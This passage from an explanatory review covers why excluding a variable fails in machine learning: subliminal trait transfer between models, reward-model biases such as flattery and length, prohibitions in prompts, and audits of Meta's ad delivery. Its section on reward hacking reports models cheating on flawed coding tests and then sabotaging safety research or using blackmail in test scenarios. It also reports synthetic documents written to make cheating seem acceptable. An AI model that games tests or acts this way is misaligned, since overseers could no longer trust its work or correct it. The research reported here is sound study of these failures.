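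The effect was strong when teacher and student started from the same base model, the network as it was before fine-tuning, and Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose that both start with parameters θ₀, and that learning the trait moves the teacher a small distance ε in direction d. Let the matrix J record how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

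$$\eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,d.$$

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is ηε|Jd|², which cannot be negative. So whatever the training inputs are, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If d was the direction that most quickly increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's preference for owls cannot fall. If the student starts from a different point than the teacher, its J and initial outputs differ from the teacher's, and the argument fails. The proof covers one very small step, so it shows why transfer is possible but doesn't predict how large it will be after thousands of steps.

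### Why the numbers carry the trait

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait in the models' internal activity. They used a steering vector, a fixed set of values that researchers add to this activity to shift a model's behaviour. They computed the vector as the average difference between the teacher's activity with the animal instruction and with a neutral one. Fine-tuning on the teacher's number lists produced a closely matching shift in the student's activity. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote the lists, students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the trait.

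The vector also predicted which traits would transfer. Among 16 animals tested in a version of the open model Qwen, students picked up a preference for most of those that the vector could make the model favour. They did not pick up a preference for four animals that the vector could not make the model favour at all.

The mechanism is similar to the lender's. The student is trained to predict the teacher's numbers, and the teacher's liking for cats slightly affected which numbers it wrote. Blank and colleagues found that adding a model's trait vector made that model's own trait-influenced lists easier to predict, so a student gains accuracy by acquiring something like the trait. Filtering out every animal word doesn't remove this incentive. Vectors from OLMo, another open model, made Qwen's lists harder to predict, which is consistent with weak transfer between different models.

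The signal in the numbers can be quite simple. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then made artificial lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. In small Pythia models, students trained on the artificial lists acquired 40–92% as much of the preference as students trained on the real ones. In OLMo models the figure was only 5–36%, and in earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers mostly destroyed the effect. A filter could check for unusual number frequencies if its designer knew to look for them, but the right check seems to differ between models.

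Filtering ordinary prose is harder. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a biased teacher paraphrase text faithfully, then filtered the paraphrases with two automated judges and a list of keywords. In tests with GPT-4.1 nano, two of the five traits still transferred strongly, two transferred weakly and one did not transfer detectably. The researchers could not rule out that slight differences in meaning had survived the filter. Their doubt is reasonable, because follow-up work on phantom transfer, a related set-up where a teacher answers everyday questions, found that people and language models could often identify traces of the preference by reading the data. Transfer between unrelated models in that set-up may therefore come from a failed filter rather than a hidden channel.

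### Is the effect an artefact of the fine-tuning method?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of one fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a model's large weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their width r is called its rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction needs only 64,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts all 16 million entries.

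Nief and colleagues varied the rank, using 10,000 number lists for each dataset. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and fell again at high ranks. It disappeared under full fine-tuning. They interpret this to mean that a model can fit the numbers either by learning their distribution directly or by acquiring the preference that produced them, and that only some ranks lead to the second solution.

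They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the text placed before a conversation. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about its favourite animal. A student trained under Qwen's default prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt and 12.9% with an empty one. For cats and eagles, most of the effect came from what the adapter did at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. Switching the adapter on only at that word restored most of the preference, and switching it off only there nearly removed it.

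If they are right, filtered data poses little risk to a developer who uses full fine-tuning or changes the system prompt. Blank and colleagues had also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. They took this as a clue to the mechanism, because students learned steering vectors less reliably when all the weights could change.

In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Lawrence Feng (2026) replied that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although lower ranks need larger steps under their way of scaling the correction. Feng reproduced the rise and fall in transfer across ranks with their learning rate. When he tuned the rate separately for each rank, low ranks transferred the trait well and the rise disappeared. High ranks and full fine-tuning still showed no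 transfer with 10,000 lists. They needed more data, up to a million lists for full fine-tuning. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times worked less well than going twice through 25,800 different ones.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) then proposed that low rank strengthens subliminal learning because it is a form of regularisation, a restriction that makes a model fit its training data in a simpler way. With 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, and a student with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time. If that explanation is right, other forms of regularisation should work too, so they added a penalty on large weights to a rank-256 adapter that had barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists. With the penalty, it acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised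 rank-8 adapter, or more strongly.

This reply refutes the claim that only LoRA at intermediate ranks can transfer a trait. Part of the practical point still holds, because full fine-tuning on datasets of the usual size for these experiments transferred almost nothing. Feng and colleagues also report each student at the learning rate that produced the most transfer while keeping its writing coherent. That is the right choice for testing whether transfer can happen, but a developer would choose the rate that suits the task and might see less transfer. The correction is about rank, so it does not explain away the dependence on the system prompt.

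Two other results count against the strong claim. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its bias with a steering vector instead of an instruction, and found transfer without LoRA. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The finding about penalties is compatible with the earlier advice to keep a system close to known behaviour. The guarantee behind that advice limits changes in behaviour in the situations where someone measures them, whereas low rank and weight penalties limit changes in the parameters. A small change in parameters can greatly alter the answer to a question about animals, and a developer who measured the student's departure from its base model only on number lists would miss the altered answer.

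### How much depends on a shared base model

Evidence has also weakened the claim that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Tang and colleagues varied the random starting weights, the training data, its order and the architecture, and found some transfer in every combination. They counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than did any of the comparison students, which were trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. Among Pythia models, 97% of students did so when they shared a base model with their teacher, and 19% did when they differed from it in both starting weights and data order.

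The effects differ more in size. Among the students that passed this test, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points with a shared base model and 0.8 points without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but using a teacher with a different base still looks like a useful precaution against it.

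Tang and colleagues also tested deletion when the student learns from the teacher's next-word probabilities instead of from finished text. They removed the names of ten animals, including plural and capitalised forms, from the probabilities that the student had to match. Transfer of a preference for bears dropped sharply, and almost none remained when one Pythia model taught a larger one. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but related words they had not removed might explain it.

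Transferred traits may also persist beyond the first student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies chains in which each student becomes the next one's teacher. In chains where the trait reached the first student, it decayed only slowly from one student to the next.

### What deletion costs the task

A designer could respond to redundant encoding by deleting everything that correlates with X. Datta and colleagues point out that enough input columns will together predict almost any protected attribute, so banning every input that predicts it would rule out most learned models.

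The first column the lender would delete is income, because it correlates with nationality. In the earlier example of 2,000 applicants, 800 from A and 500 from B cleared an income threshold. Suppose that 95% of those who clear it repay, compared with 60% of the others. A lender that approves the 1,300 who clear it can expect 65 defaults. If it deletes income and has no other useful column, it can only choose 1,300 applicants at random. It can then expect about 224 defaults, and it will turn away about 455 people who clear the threshold.

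A less drastic option keeps income but removes the part of it that nationality predicts, which is roughly what linear erasure does. After erasure, every linear readout of the representation, including one for income, has the same average in both groups. If the average income is €40,000 in A and €30,000 in B, an applicant from A who earns €35,000 counts as €5,000 below average, and an applicant from B with the same income counts as €5,000 above. The lender keeps the income differences within each group, but it treats two people with equal incomes differently because of their nationality, and it needs to know their nationality to do so.

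Developers who filter a teacher's output face the same trade-off. Discarding all of the output is the surest way to remove X, but it also loses the abilities they wanted the student to learn. If they keep some of it, they have to judge which correlates of X the task justifies keeping. They can't decide this for a column such as income from a correlation coefficient or an erasure theorem.

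## Language models trained or instructed to avoid something

Deleting all the training data that correlates with a forbidden quantity, X, would remove much of what a language model needs to learn. Developers therefore usually keep the data and try to correct the model in other ways. They can adjust the reward so that it stops favouring X, tell the model to avoid X, or try to change what the model associates with X. In most experiments on these methods, X is an unwanted habit such as flattery, long-windedness or cheating on tests.

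### How a reward model comes to favour lists

No formula can score the quality of an answer to an open question, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to do it. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and its training assumes that people choose answer 1 with probability

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

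If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts an even chance that a person will prefer either one, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly.

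Preference data don't include people's reasons for their choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list or similar structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect only formatting would fit those choices best by giving structured answers 0.64 extra points. People may like lists, or careful writers may use them more often. The extra points fit the data equally well in both cases, but they would be a mistake in the second.

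Bharadwaj and colleagues separated such features from quality by building pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate its length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then had it rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

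Four reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (an average correlation of −0.12 between having more of the feature and being chosen), while the reward models favoured them (+0.36). Language models acting as judges, which many developers use in place of people, chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

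### Corrections that go too far

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, and put the new pair into the training data with the original winner still marked as better. After further training, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

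The paper attributes the two increases to overcorrection. The original reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattery less often than people did, so reducing both preferences moved the models away from human judgement. The method makes this likely because the feature always appears in the rejected response of each new pair. This teaches a reward model to penalise the feature, when the aim was for the model to ignore it.

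*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds training pairs marked as ties. It takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them equally good. This teaches the reward model that bullet points don't make an irrelevant answer better. The paper also warns that an edit meant to change one attribute of an answer can accidentally change others, and the ties help with this problem too.

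*ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model to produce two scores from the same internal features, one that correlates with response length and one that does not. It discards the length score before reinforcement learning. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and improved the language models trained on the remaining score. But a score that is uncorrelated with length can still favour flattery or confidence.

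Several later methods are designed to keep only the features that make an answer good. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that its method's rewards depend less on length and flattery than those of strong competitors. The evidence on flattery often comes from artificial cues. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) inserts flattering phrases into part of a dataset, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) counts how often a trained model writes "Yes, you are right." A fixed phrase is easy to count, but counting it would miss flattery in other words.

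Some efforts to remove length bias have reversed it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model with no length bias would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without padding. An older model did so more often with padding. Several newer models, trained on data that their developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, did so less often with padding, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

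Fein and colleagues' remedy resembles linear erasure. They find the direction that separates padded answers from concise ones in a reward model's internal vectors, and remove it before the model computes its score. This narrowed the gap without making the reward models less accurate. It also reduced biases towards answers in particular positions and against uncertainty. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

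It worked much less well on flattery and on a preference for the writing style of particular language models. No single direction captured either bias. The easiest biases to correct are thus those that a word count or phrase search could also measure.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

Reducing one bias can also increase another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the score from a leading reward model minus a length penalty:

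$$\text{reward} = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

The experimenters set the penalty weight λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or word fragments), as intended. But the models' average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while their accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Their confidence also became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Their accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer using only that test would have missed the damage.

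When the penalty weight λ was zero, confidence and accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level, which shows that the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. They point out that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores.

A simpler explanation may be that selecting on length also changes whatever correlates with it, as in the best-of-100 example. If the starting model's longer answers are also its more hedged ones, a length penalty will raise confidence even if the reward model gives no points for it. In the experiment, a ten-token hedge lowered the score by 0.8 points when λ was 8, which is a reason to drop hedges regardless of how the reward model scores them. The published results do not distinguish between the two explanations. Under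 either one, confidence has to be measured separately, because shorter length does not show whether confidence has changed.

A developer also cannot assume that every correlated bias will grow. In a separate test, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, which suggests that a length penalty might encourage flattery. In the training experiment, however, the measure of flattery did not change significantly.

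### What a fixed set of answers cannot reveal

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but during reinforcement learning the language model produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from a failed one. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and vary only the language model that training starts from. Depending on the starting model, the correction improves quality without changing other unwanted features, improves quality but changes another unwanted feature, changes another feature without improving quality, or lowers quality. All test scores are identical in the four cases, even scores that use the true quality of every test answer.

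One reason is that the side effects of a correction depend on how features such as length and confidence correlate in the starting model's own answers, and these correlations can differ in a benchmark made from other answers.

They also found this problem in an earlier correction, which adjusts rewards so that they no longer vary with length across a whole dataset. On a standard set of prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models they tested now favoured shorter ones, three of them more strongly than they had favoured either direction before. A small invented example shows how both can be true:

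| Question | Length of answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 words | 1 |
| First | 200 words | 0 |
| Second | 300 words | 1.5 |
| Second | 400 words | 0.5 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between length and reward is zero. But the shorter answer to each of the two questions gets the higher reward, and training compares answers to the same question, so it still favours shorter answers.

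According to a second theorem, the solution is to train a language model on the corrected reward and then measure both the quality of its answers and every other unwanted feature. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reports enough to certify success by this standard. Five show quality falling in some setting. Another twelve show quality rising after training but do not report the other features. Those twelve corrections may well have worked despite the missing measurements. Even a developer who took every recommended measurement would not know how features outside the list had changed.

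### Forbidding the obvious word

A developer can also state the negative objective in a language model's prompt. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested the simplest case on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Each of 2,500 prompts called for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, but the instructions forbade the expected word.

Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the word when nothing forbade it. Call this probability P₀. Across 40,000 answers to the prompts with the prohibition, the chance of a violation roughly followed

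$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76P_0}}.$$

The model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when P₀ was 0.8 or more. The formula describes averages, and individual prompts varied widely around it.

Each layer of the model has an attention part, which brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, and a feed-forward part, which processes that information and draws on associations learned in training. In the last few of the 28 layers, the feed-forward parts raised the forbidden word's score and attention lowered it. Among prompts with high P₀, the final layer's feed-forward part added 12.4 points and attention subtracted 0.8 when the model broke the rule, compared with 9.7 and 1.2 when it obeyed. The prohibition had an effect in both cases, but a weaker one when the model broke the rule.

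To check that these layers mattered, Rana ran 250 of the prompts with the prohibition and replaced the activity in one layer at a time with that layer's activity from the same prompt without the prohibition. Replacing early layers at the point where the answer begins had no effect. When the model had obeyed, replacing the last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38. When it had disobeyed, replacing late layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the prohibition had made the word more likely.

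The prohibition usually lowered the forbidden word's probability or barely changed it, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Negative Constraints Backfire*. It raised the probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, or about 16% of all prompts. Rana suggests leaving the forbidden word out of the instruction, for example by banning all city names instead of "Paris", but has not tested this.

The test is also unusually hard to pass, because the model has to answer in exactly one word and the prohibition rules out the best one. The experiment therefore measures how the model resolves a conflict between the task and the prohibition. If nationality predicts repayment, the lender faces a similar conflict, but a milder one because it has other information to use.

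### When the model has another way to answer

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word without using a list of related words, so there are many ways to comply. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave two open models 194 Italian Taboo cards. They also counted words from the same root as a forbidden word as violations. The table gives the share of descriptions that followed the rules:

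| Model | Not told the forbidden words | Told to avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | – | 97.4% |

Without instructions, the models broke the rules in most of their descriptions, so the forbidden words were often the natural ones to use. Asking the models to avoid these words removed most violations. Reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, reduced violations further. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's few violations were all related forms of the forbidden words, not the words themselves.

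Candussio and colleagues also tried blocking the forbidden words during generation. Compliance rose to 98.5% for Gemma but fell to 92.3% for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning. Almost all the remaining failures were descriptions that included the word the other player was supposed to guess, which neither the filter nor the prompt explicitly ruled out. Blocking the forbidden words made these descriptions more common, just as the length penalty reduced one unwanted output but increased another.

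Programming tasks are closer to ordinary use. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave language models 12 tasks with six requirements each. Four of the six were conventional, and two went against what the models would normally do, such as a ban on a common way of styling web pages. The models met 99.8% of the conventional requirements and 90.5% of the unconventional ones. Compliance was about the same whether the requirements were full sentences or short tags, so poor wording probably doesn't explain the difference.

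The failures were concentrated in a few tasks. In one, which required a particular system for styling pages, 81% of runs failed. In another, which banned styling written directly into the page's elements, 90% failed. Tang concedes that some failures in the first task came from contradictory requirements, because the styling system needs a separate file and the task also demanded a single file. Tang counts only five failures as contested for this reason, but the contradiction applied to every run of that task, so the 81% is weak evidence about habits.

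A follow-up with one leading model tested eight more unusual requirements. The model met seven of them every time but broke the eighth, a ban on a standard Python library called urllib, in all nine runs. It avoided the library for the main job of fetching a web page, but used it for the minor job of splitting up the address, where the ban was easier to overlook. Tang notes that the ban may have been easy to break because it was so broad.

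These results are compatible because language models usually follow prohibitions, but fail more often when the forbidden output is what they would otherwise produce. The lack of a good alternative may make failure even more likely. When P₀ was 0.8 or more, Rana's model broke the rule in 44% of its answers, a higher rate than any model told to avoid the forbidden words in Taboo. Differences between the models may also contribute to this difference in failure rates.

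All three studies forbade something that a program could find and block in the output, such as the word "Paris" or code that imports urllib. But an instruction to ignore nationality concerns how the model reaches a decision, and a model can obey a ban on mentioning nationality while still using it, as the lender with the slanted summaries did. High compliance at Taboo is therefore not evidence that a model would follow an instruction to ignore something.

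### When training rewards what the prompt forbids

A model may stop obeying a prohibition in its prompt if training rewards the forbidden behaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute on programming tasks with flawed tests. A model could pass by cheating, for instance by making the program exit before the tests ran. The prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. Under most training settings, all four models learned to use them anyway.

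The cheating can also lead to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, though they were not rewarded for either. The usual explanation is that the models had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other misconduct, so training that strengthened the cheating strengthened the rest as well. Here X is the wider misconduct, and it returns through a correlation inside the model.

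Inoculation prompting is meant to break that link. During training, the developer tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but because its cheating now fits the instructions, training is less likely to turn it into the sort of model that breaks rules. After training, the developer removes the instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this method largely stopped the spread. It doesn't help when X is the cheating itself.

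Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct for each trained model, including scenarios where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation scored higher on misconduct than models trained with the tests repaired. Models trained with an inoculation prompt, such as one stating that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", cheated just as much but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat.

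Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They trained Olmo-7B, a small open model, with six prompts ranging from a request not to cheat to a request to cheat. The model learned to cheat with all six, soonest when it was asked to cheat and latest when it was asked not to. Rates of misconduct on the blackmail and framing tests were highest with inoculation prompts.

This is weak evidence against the method, because they ran each version only once. Inoculation is meant to stop models that learn to cheat from misbehaving in other ways, but some of their cheating models showed little other misconduct. The team also later found that the training setting used for the inoculation test tended to produce less of it, so even an effective prompt might have shown no benefit. Jose and Stastny ran five models per condition and had a clear effect to reduce, so their result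 is more informative, though it comes from one starting model and one set of tasks.

### A belief that passed its tests

An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the later training. Jose and Stastny asked whether they could give the model the same idea before that training. They generated about 56,000 documents, including invented articles, that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They trained the model on these documents mixed with ordinary text, then on the flawed programming problems.

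Before the second stage, the researchers tested whether the model had taken on the belief. The model expressed the belief when asked directly and applied it to related tasks. It also held to the belief more often than the original model did when challenged in a prompt or by a debating partner. When shown examples of the cheating it would later learn, it judged them more favourably than the original model did.

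Yet after learning to cheat, these models behaved worse than models that had never read the documents. Their misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the probability that these four runs would have the four highest scores is 1/126, or about 0.008, because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five.

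The documents alone had raised misconduct on the blackmail test, so part of the gap existed before the models learned to cheat. But the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out, and models that read the documents and then trained on repaired tests behaved better than those that learned to cheat. The documents also made models learn to cheat sooner, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, since nearly all the programs in both groups cheated by the end, and misconduct stopped rising once cheating had levelled off.

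Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link they were meant to break. A document arguing that cheating is compatible with good behaviour has to discuss the two together, and it often brings up the history of AI systems going wrong. The abridged example in the paper opens with a well-known case of a game-playing system that drove a boat in circles to collect points. A model trained on such text could learn to say that cheating is fine while also associating cheating more closely with misbehaviour.

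They also ran a control to test whether documents can change the effects of later training at all. They wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not have. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents appealed to consequences much more often when answering a set of moral questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone.

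Jose and Stastny conclude from this that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. One was designed to make a trait spread and the other to stop a trait from spreading, and the two traits have little in common. Jose and Stastny accept that the control does not identify what makes the difference. They add that more documents, better-targeted ones or a different training method might succeed where theirs failed.

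Some of Golechha and colleagues' results fit the idea that the documents strengthened the old link. They also trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking, but these documents described the tricks without trying to make them acceptable. In two of four models, misconduct rose before any reinforcement learning. If discussing the tricks is enough to cause this rise, documents written to excuse them would have to offset it, and asking the model what it believes would not reveal the problem.

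## Deployed systems that were meant to ignore or avoid something

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided how strongly X correlated with the task. In deployed systems, the correlations are those that exist among real people, often millions of them, so these systems are better evidence of whether a stated exclusion works in practice. But outsiders can rarely retrain such a system with one thing changed, so although they can usually measure what it does, they can only guess why.

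### Facebook's audiences without age, gender or postcode

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people, such as its customers, and finds other users who resemble them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords exclude protected groups from seeing housing ads. After settling in 2019, Facebook introduced a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads. It ignored age, gender, postcode, school, relationship status, and religious and political views, but still matched people on their online behaviour.

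Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested how much difference this made. They used public voter records to build lists of 10,000 people whose gender they knew, gave the same list to the ordinary tool and the tool that ignored gender, and paid to show the same ad to the two resulting audiences. With a list of only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the ordinary tool were women, compared with 91.2% through the tool that ignored gender. With a list of only men, the corresponding shares of men were over 99% and over 95%. The results for age were similar.

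Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers estimated it indirectly. They took large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina and checked how far Facebook's estimate of an audience's size fell when they excluded each list. This gave the share of each list that the audience contained:

| People on the advertiser's list | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
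|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

Most members of these audiences were on neither voter list, so the table only suggests how the whole audiences were skewed. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 new lists for each race, the skew was only slightly smaller with Special Ad Audiences.

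They also imitated an employer looking for people similar to its staff. They uploaded millions of possible email addresses ending in "@fb.com", which Facebook matched to 11,000 users, presumably its own employees. When a job ad was shown to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers.

Sapiezynski and colleagues do not believe that Facebook built the tool incorrectly. The tool appears to have ignored the listed fields, as the settlement required, while online behaviour provided much of the same information, an example of redundant encoding in a very large system. The audit was close to a controlled experiment because only the tool differed between the two audiences, but it could not identify which behaviour stood in for gender.

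Once an audience has been chosen, a second algorithm decides who in it sees the ad. When the researchers used one audience they expected to be roughly balanced by gender, 72% of those who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, give three possible reasons for such a skew. The platform may predict that one group will find the ad more relevant, the groups may really differ in how often they respond, or other advertisers may have made one group more expensive to reach. In an earlier study of ads for science and technology careers, women saw fewer of the ads because reaching women cost more. A skew can therefore arise even if the platform's predictions do not depend on gender.

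### Measuring the gap and correcting it

In 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its housing ads. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the settlement ended the use of Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and required a new system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), to reduce disparities in ad delivery.

VRS measures gender and race instead of trying to hide them. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. For each ad, it compares a group's share of impressions, meaning the times the ad appears on someone's screen, with that group's share of all ad impressions among the people eligible to see it:

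$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\text{eligible share}_g - \text{delivered share}_g\right|.$$

If women account for 50% of eligible impressions but 60% of an ad's actual impressions, the variance is 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men would remove the gap.

Meta holds an automatic auction each time it has space to show someone an ad. VRS changes delivery by raising or lowering the ad's bid for particular people. The part of the system that chooses these adjustments receives the latest variance and a list of numbers summarising the potential viewer, but not that person's gender or race. It can move impressions from women to men only if the numbers contain some information about gender. VRS therefore relies on the same redundant encoding that undermined Special Ad Audiences. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if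 VRS achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used the demographic attributes directly.

Meta reported its own tests in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where its Variance Reduction System (VRS) significantly reduced variance in simulations and live comparisons. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) carried out the first independent test on real ads, in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran each ad twice, to separate but similar audiences, and turned VRS on for one of the runs by labelling the ad as a housing ad. None of the ads was really for housing, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules.

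Of the 36 pairs, 18 measured variance by race and 18 measured variance by gender. Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was usually below 5% even without VRS.

The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery of all their VRS ads. That assumes VRS reaches its target on average. The test is therefore good evidence that VRS gives different ads a similar racial mix, but weaker evidence that this is the mix Meta was supposed to reach.

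On average, ads reached 9.8% fewer people with VRS on, and reaching each person cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six comparisons using an ad for a hair product, both groups saw less of the ad, so the disparity shrank partly because the group that had been seeing more of it lost access.

Meta also applies VRS to job and credit ads, although the settlement does not require it. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair-product ad, whose audience was 60–65% Black without VRS. Labelling it as a housing ad reduced that share to 43–44%, but labelling it as a job or credit ad reduced it only to 55–60%. Meta says it uses the same framework for all three categories. The researchers suggest that it applies looser targets to job and credit ads, but they could not check this because Meta has not published those targets.

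### What the settlement counts

Like the noisy measure M in the earlier arithmetic, the settlement's measure can improve while access to housing ads does not, because it counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero.

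The targets also give every ad the same weight. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 81% must have a variance by race of 10% or less, so 19% can exceed that limit. If Meta let the largest ads exceed it, that 19% could account for most impressions. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. There is no evidence that Meta has done this.

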